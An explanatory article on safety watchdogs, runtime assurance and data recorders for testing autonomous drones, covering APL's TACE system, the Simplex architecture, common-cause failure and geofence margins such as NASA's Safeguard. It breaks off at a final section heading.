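# Watchdogs and Black-Box Recorders for Autonomous Vehicles

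## What a watchdog and a recorder do on an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is an aircraft, car, boat or other machine whose software chooses its actions, with no driver or remote pilot commanding each move. A watchdog and a recorder can make such a vehicle safer to test and use. The watchdog is a monitor, separate from that software, that checks the vehicle against set limits and can take control away from the software. The recorder stores data from each run, which investigators later use to establish what the vehicle did and, where the data allow, why.

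Watchdogs and recorders exist for both aircraft and road vehicles, but much of their vocabulary comes from American military test ranges, the areas of land, sea and airspace where the armed forces try out new equipment. The main source is TACE, a system for testing autonomous drones that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has developed since the early 2010s.

### One drone and its parts

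One example of an autonomous vehicle is a small fixed-wing drone that has to search part of a test range for a moving ground vehicle. *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, Johns Hopkins University's patent on the TACE design, describes the parts such an aircraft carries. Sensors such as a satellite-navigation receiver, an altimeter and an inertial unit measure its position, height and heading, and it may also have a camera to look for objects. The autonomy engine is the software that uses the task and the sensor data to decide what the drone does next, and it produces waypoints, the points to which the drone should fly. The autopilot is the lower-level controller that flies the drone to those waypoints and keeps it stable. A radio link connects the drone to an operator on the ground, who sets the task but leaves the steering to the autonomy engine, unlike the operator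 of a remotely piloted drone.

For a test, the range staff install a second set of equipment on the drone. In the patent's design, this set has its own navigation sensors, its own radio to a separate ground station, and its own processor, which runs the watchdog. Before take-off, the test director gives the watchdog a list of limits to enforce, called constraints, and an action to take if the drone breaks each one, called a remediation. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes flight tests of four kinds of constraint: a boundary, a minimum distance from other aircraft, a maximum bank angle, and a live radio link.

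Suppose the camera picks up the ground vehicle close to the edge of the permitted area, and the autonomy engine sets a waypoint beyond the edge to follow it. The autopilot flies to whatever waypoint it receives. Once the drone crosses the edge, the watchdog detects the violation, blocks the autonomy engine's waypoints and sends the autopilot its own, such as a point inside the range to circle. *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) compares the watchdog to a multiplexer, a switch that lets one of several inputs through to a single output. The autopilot flies the drone throughout, and only the source of its waypoints changes. The autonomy engine stays cut off until the drone is safe and the test director resumes the test. Johns Hopkins University also describes a milder arrangement, in which the watchdog first checks whether the drone responds correctly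 by itself and takes over only if it does not.

A recorder collects data throughout. In the patent, the watchdog is also the recorder. It stores the readings of its own navigation sensors and can send them to the ground over its own radio. In the version that Lutz and colleagues describe, the ground station also receives the status of each constraint, the state of any remediation, and whether the autonomy engine or the watchdog is in control. Without that last item, a reader could see from a log of positions that a drone turned back at the boundary, but could easily credit the autonomy engine with a turn the watchdog made.

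The ground vehicle in this example can be simulated. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) uses live-virtual-constructive testing, in which a real vehicle (live) reacts to simulated ones controlled by people (virtual) or software (constructive). The test equipment feeds the autonomy engine the data its sensors would have produced if the simulated objects were real.

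### Why a remote pilot's override is not enough

*Testing Without Being a Tester* (Barton, 2025) interviews Bill D'Amico, who managed the TACE project. He thinks a watchdog's automatic override becomes necessary when the aircraft is out of sight, when there are many targets or a swarm of fast vehicles, or when the test link drops. He acknowledges that a safety officer could in principle do the same work by following the drone on a map and taking over by radio when it strays, and that the demonstrations he describes used only two slow aircraft on one simple mission. His view is an engineer's judgement, and he cites no trial comparing a safety officer with the watchdog, but simple arithmetic supports it. Two drones approaching head-on at 20 metres a second each close a 200-metre gap in five seconds, and in that time a person has to notice the danger, choose a response and get a command through.

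An operator's stop command may not reach the vehicle. Vehicles are given autonomy partly because operators cannot count on reaching them. Scheidt and colleagues have in mind flights over the horizon and places where communications fail. TACE's radio software sends safety messages, such as an emergency stop, before all other traffic, and stores whatever it cannot send until the connection returns. The priority helps when the link is crowded, but if the link is down, the stop command waits on the ground while the drone keeps flying. APL therefore put the watchdog on the aircraft and made loss of contact one of the faults it manages. Contact with the ground can be set as a constraint, so that losing it triggers a remediation.

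The watchdog still needs the radio for some checks. It can check a boundary or a bank angle from measurements on the aircraft, but checking a minimum distance from another aircraft also requires that aircraft's position. In the system of Lutz and colleagues, information about the aircraft's surroundings comes from the ground station by radio. The watchdog also doesn't replace the pilot. Lutz and colleagues require the option of direct remote control, and the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), common guidance for American ranges on experimental drones, calls for human safety monitors with the power to stop operations.

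### Responses that nobody can list in advance

A conventional acceptance test starts from a table that lists the response the system should make in each condition. Scheidt and colleagues explain why this fails for an autonomous vehicle, using a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. The designer of an automatic system fixes its response to each stimulus, while the designer of an autonomous system fixes only a method of solving problems, and the software works out the response at run time.

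The table for such a system is too large to write. Ten conditions with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, which would take more than three hundred years to test at one per second. The true number is larger because other actors respond to the vehicle's moves, the vehicle responds to theirs, and the operator may change the objectives mid-mission. The vehicle also acts on its own picture of the world, so losing a sensor can change its behaviour even when nothing outside has changed. Lutz and colleagues also consider an enemy who deliberately falsifies that picture.

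A watchdog avoids part of the difficulty because limits are much easier to list than responses. Nobody can write down every route that a drone might take in search of a target, but a range officer can define a rectangular boundary with four numbers, and the check is the same whatever route the drone took. However, a watchdog enforces only the limits that someone thought of. The Range Commanders Council warns that test vehicles with few flight hours may have hazards and operating limits that nobody has yet identified, and these can't be on any list of constraints. Staying within the limits also doesn't show that the drone did its job well, which Scheidt and colleagues would judge by the effect of its actions on the operator's objectives.

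### Soft and hard termination

Hard termination irreversibly ends motion or flight for that run, for example by cutting the engine, and the vehicle may be lost. Soft termination ends or suspends the test by bringing the vehicle to a safe state from which staff can recover it or continue the test.

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets detailed rules for hard termination on American ranges. It defines a flight termination system as one that ends a vehicle's flight, and it covers hardware including destruct charges, shutdown valves and parachutes. A parachute may save much of the aircraft, but it is still hard termination because the flight cannot resume after it opens. The standard also describes a wider flight safety system, which adds tracking and status data and may include a way to command the vehicle's flight controls and put it into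 a recovery mode. This command capability comes close to soft termination, but the standard makes it an optional addition to the termination system, not a substitute.

Soft termination saves the aircraft and lets testing continue. During what Lutz and colleagues call a "soft test termination or suspension of the test", the test director examines the situation and decides whether to repeat the scenario under slightly different conditions or move on to another. D'Amico, in his interview with Barton, gives another reason for soft termination. The test engineer will want to run the same sequence again to learn whether the software repeats its behaviour and whether the override works a second time.

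Soft termination works only if something on the vehicle can still fly it. The TACE watchdog sends its orders to the autopilot, so it could not act if the autopilot died or a control surface broke. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests, on small drones, of a safety system for flights over cities that runs independently of an unassured autopilot. For some flights, ranges also want a blunter backup. The Range Commanders Council's 2018 criteria call, where necessary, for an independent and highly reliable flight safety system, such as flight termination, to keep a drone inside its airspace.

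When its automated driving cannot continue, a road vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. This is the counterpart to the loiter point, since a car on a public road cannot circle while people decide what to do.

### From the watchdog timer to TACE

The term "watchdog" comes from computing, where a watchdog timer is a counter, usually in its own circuit, that runs down towards zero. A working program regularly resets the counter. If the program hangs, the counter runs out and the circuit resets the processor. The timer needs no information about the program's purpose, which makes it simple and cheap, but it can detect only that the resets have stopped. Autonomy software could steer towards the wrong side of a boundary and still reset the counter on schedule. A vehicle watchdog is also separate from the software, but it checks the vehicle's behaviour.

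The idea of an outside authority that can end a flight, whatever the vehicle's own controls are doing, came from range safety. Explosives are better suited to a missile over an empty range than to a drone over a town, so the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) looked at options other than "destruct" for unmanned aircraft over populated areas and beyond the reach of a line-of-sight termination signal.

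Lowman and Van Besien trace the first TACE watchdog to spacecraft software that APL developed between 2006 and 2012 and that NASA's Solar Probe used for its autonomy. Controllers may wait minutes or hours before they can decide what to do about a fault, so a spacecraft needs a way to reach a safe mode without them. A drone whose radio has failed is in a similar position, but it has less time and may have several faults at once.

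Johns Hopkins University filed its provisional patent application on 20 December 2012 and received the patent in September 2016. D'Amico told Barton that the proposal for the system, now called TACE, was named STACIE until the sponsor said at the last minute that it would accept only four-letter abbreviations. The full name that APL still uses, Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments, matches the original abbreviation. APL demonstrated the system on test ranges from 2014. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) reports that an Air Force team flew with it at Edwards Air Force Base in California in February 2019. APL has since presented TACE as a watchdog for "runtime assurance", the wider engineering term for keeping a system safe in operation by monitoring an untrusted controller and switching to a trusted one when needed.

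### What "black box" means

*Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems* (D'Amico and Young, 2018) lists on one slide what an architecture for testing autonomy needs. Under watchdog capabilities, the slide lists decision aids for the operator on the ground and on-board hardware for "soft" test termination (quotation marks in the original). Under black-box and white-box capabilities, it lists "What happened & why did it happen".

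The slide listed needs rather than finished work. Scheidt and colleagues had paired the terms the same way three years earlier, when their black-box testing was running but their white-box testing was still under development. In 2018, Lutz and colleagues still listed white-box testing as something to explore.

"Black box" has three meanings in this literature. In the Johns Hopkins University patent, the watchdog can act as a "black box" recorder of flight data, like those on airliners. The patent also uses the term for the autonomy engine, which the test equipment supplies with data and observes without opening. Software testers use the term for a method. Lutz and colleagues explain that a black-box tester, unlike a white-box tester, does not know the internal structure of the item under test.

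"Black box" can mean a crash-proof recorder, as on an airliner, or a system tested without access to its internal workings. The two meanings conflict when a crash-proof recorder stores data from inside the autonomy engine, which testers would call white-box data. It is safer to name records by where their data come from. A black-box record covers what the vehicle sensed, what commands it received and what it did, all of which engineers can collect without access to the autonomy engine's internal workings. A white-box record contains the engine's internal beliefs, options, scores and choices, which can help explain why it acted.

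For the drone that followed its target over the boundary, the black-box record would contain the track, the waypoint beyond the edge and the moment the watchdog took over. It would not show whether the autonomy engine had stored the boundary in the wrong place or had stored it correctly but given the pursuit a higher score than staying inside it, because the flight would look the same from outside in either case. The first fault calls for a corrected map, and the second for a change in how the software weighs its options.

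## Keeping the watchdog independent of the autonomy software

The watchdog can turn a drone back at the boundary only if it still works after the fault that sent the drone there. Suppose the watchdog and the autonomy engine run on one computer, and the engine's image-processing code fills the memory. The engine freezes after sending a waypoint outside the range, and the watchdog's boundary check freezes too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two parts that engineers meant to fail separately.

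A watchdog can have its own computer and still depend on the vehicle for position data, so each part has to be checked for independence. The table compares the TACE designs in the patent and the 2018 paper. The patent describes an intended design, not a particular aircraft. The 2018 paper describes equipment flown on the Lynx, a small hand-launched drone, at Edwards Air Force Base.

| Part | Patent (Johns Hopkins University) | Lynx tests (Lutz and colleagues) |
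|---|---|---|
| Processor | Separate, in the test payload | Separate, a second Raspberry Pi |
| Software | Separate watchdog module | Separate watchdog software |
| Navigation sensors | The payload's own | The vehicle's telemetry |
| Power | No separate supply specified | No separate supply specified |
| Radio | The payload's own, to its own ground station | A TACE link, plus the vehicle's native control link |
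| Path to the actuators | Through the vehicle's autopilot | Through the vehicle's autopilot |

### Processor and software

On a shared processor, the autonomy engine can stop the watchdog by crashing the operating system or using up the memory. It can also delay the watchdog's checks. Lowman and Van Besien ran an experimental TACE watchdog's checks once a second. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 20 metres between checks, and if a busy processor delays a check by three seconds, the drone covers another 60 metres.

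The test staff at Edwards wanted to keep malfunctions in the autonomy software away from the watchdog, so the Lynx carried two Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers. Two computers of the same model can still share a design defect, and two in the same payload bay can overheat together. The Boeing 777's flight controls reduce the first risk by using processors from different manufacturers. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's class slides on a 2001 paper of the same name by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes three parallel control channels, each with an Intel, a Motorola and an AMD processor. A defect in one manufacturer's chip would leave the other two manufacturers' chips working.

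A watchdog on a separate computer can still share code, and therefore defects, with the autonomy software. In 2018 the TACE team was rebuilding the watchdog as a set of services within UxAS, Air Force Research Laboratory software that assigns tasks and plans routes for teams of drones. UxAS services exchange messages, and a designer can insert a monitor between them. The services can run on several computers or in a single process, where one crash could stop them all. Lutz and colleagues put the watchdog and the autonomy services on separate processors. However, TACE and UxAS both use a messaging library called ZeroMQ, so a defect in that library could affect both computers, although Lutz and colleagues report no such fault.

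### Navigation sensors

An error in a shared position sensor is hard to notice because everything else keeps working. Suppose the drone's satellite-navigation receiver reports a position 100 metres west of the true one. The autonomy engine sets a permitted waypoint 50 metres inside the eastern boundary, and the autopilot flies until the reported position matches it. The drone is now 50 metres outside the range. A watchdog that uses the same telemetry, the data the vehicle transmits about its position and motion, also places the drone 50 metres inside the boundary, so it does not intervene.

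The patent's design would catch this error, because test staff can set its watchdog to rely only on the payload's own navigation sensors. In the Lynx design, the watchdog checks the constraints against telemetry from the test platform, so a wrong position can cause errors in both the autopilot and the watchdog. Lutz and colleagues do not explain this choice. One factor may have been that small drones have little room, weight or power to spare for extra equipment, a constraint mentioned in *Services-Based Testing of Autonomy (SBTA)* (Eaton, Chong and Maciejewski, 2018), a paper on the same Edwards test programme.

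Separate sensors help a watchdog detect a problem more than they help it respond. In the example, a watchdog with an accurate receiver would order the drone back to a loiter point, but the autopilot would still navigate with the faulty receiver. With a loiter point 300 metres inside the eastern boundary, the drone would circle safely about 200 metres inside, but with one 80 metres inside, it would circle outside the range. Test staff therefore need to place loiter points further inside the boundary than the largest navigation error they expect, or give the watchdog a way to steer that does not use the autopilot's position estimate.

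Two satellite receivers also depend on the same satellites. A jammer can block both, and a false signal can give both the same wrong position. Eaton and colleagues raise the possibility of such spoofing and consider the vehicle's position over time probably the most important data to measure independently in a test. A ground radar could measure it without satellite signals. Lowman and Van Besien list integration with range radars among TACE's features, though they don't say whether the watchdog uses the radar tracks. Other designers have put the independent sensors on the aircraft, as NASA did with Safeguard, a boundary monitor for drones.

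### Power and radio

If a shared battery or power converter fails, it can disable the engine and the watchdog at once. A surge in motor current can also briefly pull the voltage down, which may restart the watchdog's computer while the autopilot keeps flying. The drone then has no watchdog until the computer has booted. A small separate battery for the watchdog would prevent that restart. If the main battery died, the watchdog still could not fly the drone home, because the autopilot and an electric motor would have stopped too, but the payload could keep recording and transmit the drone's last position.

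If the operator and the test director share one radio, its failure can cut off both. The patent gives the watchdog a separate radio and ground station, so staff may still reach it after the operator has lost contact with the drone. The Lynx design also has two links, one for TACE and the drone's native control link. Two radios protect against a broken transmitter or a failed ground station, but a hill or a broadband jammer can still block both.

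The Navy's Atlantic Test Range wanted to keep a drone inside a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace without adding another processor to the aircraft. According to Lutz and colleagues, it ran TACE's boundary functions on the ground as a decision aid for the drone's operator. This software keeps running if the drone's computer crashes, but the operator needs a working radio link to act on its warnings. Eaton and colleagues recommend monitors both on board and on the ground, with the boundary and aircraft-limit checks on board.

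### The path to the actuators

Every published version of TACE depends on the vehicle's own autopilot to carry out its commands, so a failed autopilot or a loose cable between the two would disable the watchdog. The Lynx used a Pixhawk, an open-hardware autopilot design, which received commands through MAVLink, a standard drone protocol. A diagram of the on-board equipment by Lutz and colleagues also includes a "Backup GNC" (guidance, navigation and control), but they do not explain it, so it is weak evidence that the aircraft had a second way to fly.

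The software that connects the watchdog to the autopilot is also part of the safety system. In the 2015 design, Scheidt and colleagues sent the watchdog's commands through a small client program tailored to the software and hardware of the vehicle under test. Thuloweit reports that the TACE payload itself is not specific to one aircraft. Edwards Air Force Base's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* (2019) shows engineers preparing it for flight on a jet-powered drone in July 2019. But a new type of vehicle may need new connecting code, and a mistake in that code could block a correct command from the watchdog. Lutz and colleagues describe the early connections as very specific to each aircraft, which was one reason for moving to UxAS.

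TACE sits between the autonomy engine and the autopilot, so it can block the engine's commands by not forwarding them. A watchdog connected alongside the engine would have to make the autopilot ignore one source and follow another. If that watchdog failed, the engine would keep flying the drone without supervision, whereas if a watchdog in the middle fails, the engine's commands may stop reaching the autopilot, and the result depends on what the autopilot does without them. In an early simulation, a logical fault left the TACE watchdog with no active state, and Lowman and Van Besien found the aircraft adrift.

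A human operator is the backup for that case. In Eaton and colleagues' design, the drone's native radio controller can command the autopilot directly and override the watchdog. They also want to be able to isolate the autonomy software completely and return to the aircraft's basic controls. They cite the F-16 VISTA, a research jet whose experimental control changes switch off when the pilot chooses or when the aircraft exceeds a set safety limit. On a drone, this backup still depends on the radio and the autopilot.

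Because the watchdog sits in the middle, the autonomy software also depends on it. Johns Hopkins APL describes TACE as monitoring the autonomy engine's commands and passing position, speed, orientation and sensor data back to the engine. If TACE delays or corrupts those data, the engine may fly badly, and testers could mistake a defect in their own equipment for one in the autonomy software.

### The Simplex architecture

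A working watchdog is of little use if the controller that takes over is as unreliable as the one it replaces. Sha (2001) addressed this problem with the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is the simplest illustration. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines a slow sorting program that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program runs first, behind a verified guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A quick check then tests whether the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts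 the list, so the final answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

Control commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. A sharp left turn may be a mistake or a good way around an obstacle. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would lead to. A high-performance controller normally runs the vehicle, with a simple high-assurance controller as backup. Decision logic monitors the vehicle's state and switches to the backup if a command might put the vehicle in a state from which the backup could not recover.

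The switch to the simple controller has to happen before the vehicle reaches an operating limit. In Foo's account, the vehicle's state *x* is a list of numbers such as speed, angle and rate of turn, and the operating limits enclose a many-sided region of permitted states. Inside that region, the designer fits an ellipsoid, which can take the form *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1 if states are measured from the target. The designer chooses the matrix *P* so that, under the simple controller, any state that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside and moves towards the target. Switching at the ellipsoid's edge is therefore safe. A larger ellipsoid gives the complex controller more freedom, so the designer looks for the largest that fits. The method requires a mathematical model that can be broken into approximately linear pieces. Where no precise model exists, engineers may have to find the recovery region by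 experiment.

Sha also argued for one simple, trusted part on the grounds that splitting a fixed amount of effort among three complex programs that vote can be less reliable than spending it all on one program. In the model that Foo reproduces, a program's reliability is *R* = e^(−*C*/*E*), where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort spent on it. With *C* = 1 and *E* = 10, a single program has a reliability of about 90%. If three teams share the same effort, each program's reliability is only 74%, and a majority vote among them gives 3*R*² − 2*R*³, or about 83%. The vote is less reliable than the single program even though the model assumes that the three programs fail independently.

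A checker does much better under the same assumptions. If the system tries the three programs in turn and a perfect test rejects every wrong answer, reliability rises to 1 − (1 − *R*)³, or about 98%. A perfect test is hard to build, so 98% is a best case. The comparison still explains why designers would put their effort into a checker and keep it simple enough to verify.

The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

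Sha requires the simple part to stay uncorrupted by faults in the complex part, run on time, and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. TACE's second processor helps with the first two. Sha would go further and put the simple controller in a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, so that it needs no operating system.

TACE follows Simplex only in part, because its watchdog relies on the autopilot for stability. In Sha's aviation example, a complex guidance system also steers a simpler autopilot, but that autopilot is certified to Level A, the highest grade for aviation software. Lutz and colleagues claim no such certification for the Pixhawk autopilot. A verified watchdog cannot guarantee a safe recovery if the autopilot is unverified.

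### Doer/checker pairs and ASTM F3269

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, calls a related pattern doer/checker. The doer works out what the vehicle should do, and the checker tests that output against safety rules and can block it. Developers can then concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker, provided it catches every dangerous output and does not fail unnoticed. The checker must also stay on while the vehicle is driving itself, unlike the factory emergency braking on Uber's test car, which Uber disabled while its own software was driving.

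A basic doer/checker pair shuts the function down when the checker finds a fault, which is acceptable if the machine is safe without commands. A car on a motorway or a drone in the air still needs something to steer it after the shutdown. In Simplex the simple controller does this, and in TACE the remediation does.

For unmanned aircraft, the standards body ASTM International turned this family of designs into F3269, a standard practice published in October 2017 for safely bounding the flight behaviour of aircraft that contain "complex functions". Eaton and colleagues describe it as guidance on the evidence for a runtime-assurance architecture on highly automated drones. It mainly concerns aircraft in production, but they argue that the same concept can protect a test. A production monitor supervises finished software, while a test watchdog may have to supervise a new version of the autonomy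 engine on every flight.

### The Pentagon's 2025 guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends two ways to separate safety-critical software, such as flight control, from software for other tasks. One is code isolation, and the other is to develop the two kinds of software on separate platforms, for example ones separated by air gaps.

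The department expects the main benefit to be faster testing. Developers must still run full tests after changing critical modules, but only limited tests after changing others. A team testing a drone, for example, could revise its target-search code every week without repeating every test of the flight controls. This depends on the search code being truly isolated from the flight controls. If they share a messaging library, a "noncritical" update to that library could reach the flight controls with only light testing. The department acknowledges that isolation takes more time and money at the start, and that its full benefits require an open, modular architecture.

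The department also recommends runtime assurance, which it describes as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy under test, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. The wrapper has authority to guide the system to a fail-safe condition. It should accept any algorithm that meets its interface requirements, however complex, and allow a quick takeover so that testing can resume. The department gives TACE as an example.

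Some of the recommended features make it harder to keep the wrapper simple and separate. The department suggests that machine learning may help detect anomalies, but a learned detector can be as hard to verify as the software it monitors. The department also wants the monitor to evaluate the system's internal state as well as its external performance, but a watchdog that relies on the autonomy engine's reports about its own health can inherit the engine's errors. Designers can reduce this risk by using those reports to raise alarms earlier, and using a simple check of independent measurements for the final decision on a boundary or a bank angle.

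According to the guidebook, runtime assurance makes a system more complex, uses computing power and itself needs verification. The guidebook describes defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, as "a significant challenge". The department gives no measurements of how much either method reduces accidents. Neither recommendation specifies separate navigation sensors, a separate power supply or a separate path to the actuators, so a developer could follow both and keep the shared parts that weaken the Lynx design.

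### How much a shared fault matters

A short calculation shows how quickly shared faults can cancel the benefit of a second channel. Suppose each of two channels fails with probability *p* on a given flight, and a share *b* of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both. The probability that a common cause disables both is *bp*. Each channel also fails separately with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, so the probability that both do so on the same flight is that number squared. Together:

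Probability that both fail ≈ *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and no common causes, both channels fail on one flight in a million. If one failure in ten has a common cause, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one flight in ten thousand. The second channel is still worth having, but the risk is about a hundred times higher than with independent channels.

| Share of common failures, *b* | Both fail, per million flights (*p* = 0.001) | Both fail, per million flights (*p* = 0.0001) |
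|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 |

Making each channel ten times more reliable cuts the joint risk a hundredfold if the channels share no causes of failure, but only about tenfold when *b* is 0.1. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the *bp* term would remain.

The formula assumes that the channels are equally reliable, that every common cause disables both, and that all other failures are independent. It also adds the two probabilities without subtracting their overlap, which makes a negligible difference when both are this small. Finally, it assumes that both channels are working at the start of each flight. A watchdog that failed unnoticed on an earlier flight would violate that assumption, so staff need to test it before each flight.

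On a test range, an experimental autonomy engine may err far more often than the watchdog, so the assumption of equal reliability fits poorly. Suppose the engine breaks a limit on one flight in ten and the watchdog fails on one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, they coincide on one flight in ten thousand. If a tenth of the watchdog's failures also cause the engine to break a limit, both fail on about 1.9 flights in ten thousand. The common cause nearly doubles the risk, far less than the hundredfold increase for two equally reliable channels. This relative increase grows as the engine improves, because coincidental failures become rarer while the shared ones remain.

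*b* is the hardest value to establish. According to Foo's summary, Sha objected to voting among several programs because no method can guarantee that their faults are independent, and no reliable method can measure the effect of faults that may be correlated. The 0.1 used here is an illustration, not an estimate for TACE. Engineers can still set a lower bound on the joint risk from the shared parts they know about. If a receiver that supplies both the autopilot and the watchdog sends a drone over the boundary unnoticed on one flight in ten thousand, improving the watchdog's processor or code cannot bring the risk below that.

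## Detecting that a safety limit has been crossed

A watchdog with its own computer, sensors and power can still act too late. It has to detect a problem while the vehicle has room to turn or stop. How much warning it gets depends on which of TACE's four kinds of constraint is involved: a boundary, a minimum distance, a platform limit such as bank angle, or a live radio link.

The watchdog enforces a boundary by comparing the drone's position with a closed line on a map. Scheidt and colleagues tested "go" areas, which the drone had to stay inside, and "no-go" areas, which it had to stay out of. The test director or the range safety officer can add or change these areas during a flight.

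A minimum-distance check depends on how recently the other drone's position arrived by radio. If that position is two seconds old and the other drone flies at 20 metres a second, it may be 40 metres from the position the watchdog is using. Platform limits, such as the maximum bank angle, can be crossed even faster. A drone rolling at 60 degrees a second could go from 44 to 104 degrees of bank between two checks one second apart, so a watchdog with a 45-degree limit would react only after the wings had passed vertical.

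A lost link produces no measurement, so the watchdog has to track how long it has gone without a message. Suppose the ground station sends one message a second and the radio loses one in ten at random. A watchdog that reacts to a single missing message would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, false alarms fall to about one every 18 minutes, but a real loss goes undetected for three seconds, or 60 metres of flight. Real radios tend to lose messages in bursts, which makes false alarms more frequent than this.

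For their flights at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army range in Maryland, Scheidt and colleagues wrote short scenarios meant to make the autonomy engine break the limits. They report that the watchdog could prevent unsafe actions, but they give no rates of missed violations or false alarms.

### Why a check on present position acts too late

The TACE watchdog intervenes only after the drone has violated a constraint. If the constraint is set at the true edge of the range, the drone is already outside when the correction starts, and it flies further out while it turns.

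Take a fixed-wing drone flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres a second in still air. It turns by banking, which tilts its lift *L* sideways. In a level turn at bank angle *φ*, the vertical part of the lift balances the weight, so *L* cos *φ* = *mg*. The sideways part bends the flight path into a circle of radius *R*, so *L* sin *φ* = *mv*²/*R*. Dividing one equation by the other gives the turn radius:

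*R* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*)

At a bank of 30 degrees, *R* is 400/(9.81 × 0.577), or about 71 metres. The drone stops approaching the boundary once it has turned through 90 degrees, and by then it has moved 71 metres closer. If the watchdog checks once a second, the drone may pass the watchdog's line just after a check and fly 20 metres before the next one. If the autopilot and control surfaces take half a second to respond, the drone covers another 10 metres. The watchdog's line must therefore lie about 101 metres inside the true boundary. Checking ten times a second cuts the margin to about 83 metres.

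| Speed | Turn radius at 30° bank | Margin, one check a second | Margin, ten checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18 m | 33 m | 24 m |
| 20 m/s | 71 m | 101 m | 83 m |
| 40 m/s | 282 m | 342 m | 306 m |

Checking more often reduces the margin, but at 20 metres a second most of it is the distance needed to turn, which grows with the square of the speed. Wind can also matter more than the check rate. With a tailwind of 5 metres a second, the drone covers more ground during the delays, drifts towards the boundary throughout the turn, and has to turn past 90 degrees before it stops approaching the boundary. The margin for one check a second rises from 101 to about 138 metres. Any error in the measured position must be added to these figures.

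Margins this large can make a small range almost unusable. On a square range 300 metres across, a 101-metre margin on every side leaves only about 11% of the area for flying. A watchdog can recover some of that area if it uses the drone's heading as well as its position. A drone approaching the boundary at 45 degrees needs a margin of only about 42 metres, because it covers less distance towards the boundary during the delays and has less far to turn. This smaller margin is safe only if the drone does not turn towards the boundary before the next check, and a faulty autonomy engine might make it do so.

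### Safeguard's moving boundaries

NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a device for geofencing, which means keeping a drone inside or outside areas defined by coordinates. Safeguard recalculates its margin throughout the flight. In their 2016 design paper, *SAFEGUARD*, Dill, Young and Hayhurst argue that losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a safety catastrophe, because the danger is to people, property and other aircraft. A drone that crashes inside an empty area has therefore failed safely, so Safeguard's last resort is hard termination, for example by cutting power to the motors.

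The device has its own processor, satellite receiver, inertial unit and altimeter, and is designed to work without data from the rest of the drone during flight. Optical isolators on its outputs keep stray signals from travelling back into it. At start-up, both of its control lines signal a violation, and they change to "compliant" only when the device has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits. This prevents the drone from taking off if the device has not started properly.

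Safeguard uses three boundaries for each area. The hard boundary is the real limit, which the operator loads before the flight. The terminate boundary lies a distance *ε* inside the hard boundary, where *ε* is the furthest the drone could travel after termination begins. The warning boundary lies a distance *ρε* inside the hard boundary, where *ρ* is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses. With *ε* at 20 metres and *ρ* at 1.5, for example, Safeguard would send a warning 30 metres from the hard boundary and end the flight at 20 metres. The warning goes to the autopilot, which can still turn the drone back. The termination signal goes to a separate mechanism, because Safeguard's designers assume that the autopilot has failed by then.

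The predicted path is thus that of a falling drone, not the route the autonomy engine has planned. Dill and colleagues simulated these falls for a hovering multirotor and a fixed-wing drone. The multirotor can change direction quickly, so its possible landing points lie at nearly equal distances all around it. The fixed-wing drone's possible landing points form a fan ahead of it.

*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes how a later version calculated *ε*. The calculation starts with the path of an object falling freely from the drone's current height and speed. A fall from 30 metres takes √(2 × 30/9.81), or about 2.5 seconds, during which a drone moving at 5 metres a second travels 12.4 metres. The software can also assume that the drone accelerates unexpectedly for 0.55 seconds before it falls. An acceleration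 of 4 metres per second squared would add 2.2 metres a second to its speed and about 5 metres to the distance it travels during the fall. The software then adds allowances for navigation error, for wind and drag during the fall, and for smoothing the corners of the boundary.

This version also ends the flight if the drone exceeds its altitude limit, if either of its two satellite-navigation sources fails, or if the two disagree too much. A broken receiver can therefore bring down an otherwise working drone in the middle of its permitted area, which is reasonable over an empty field but would be much harder to defend over a crowd. Comparing the two sources also would not detect a falsified signal that shifted both equally.

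### What NASA's flight tests found

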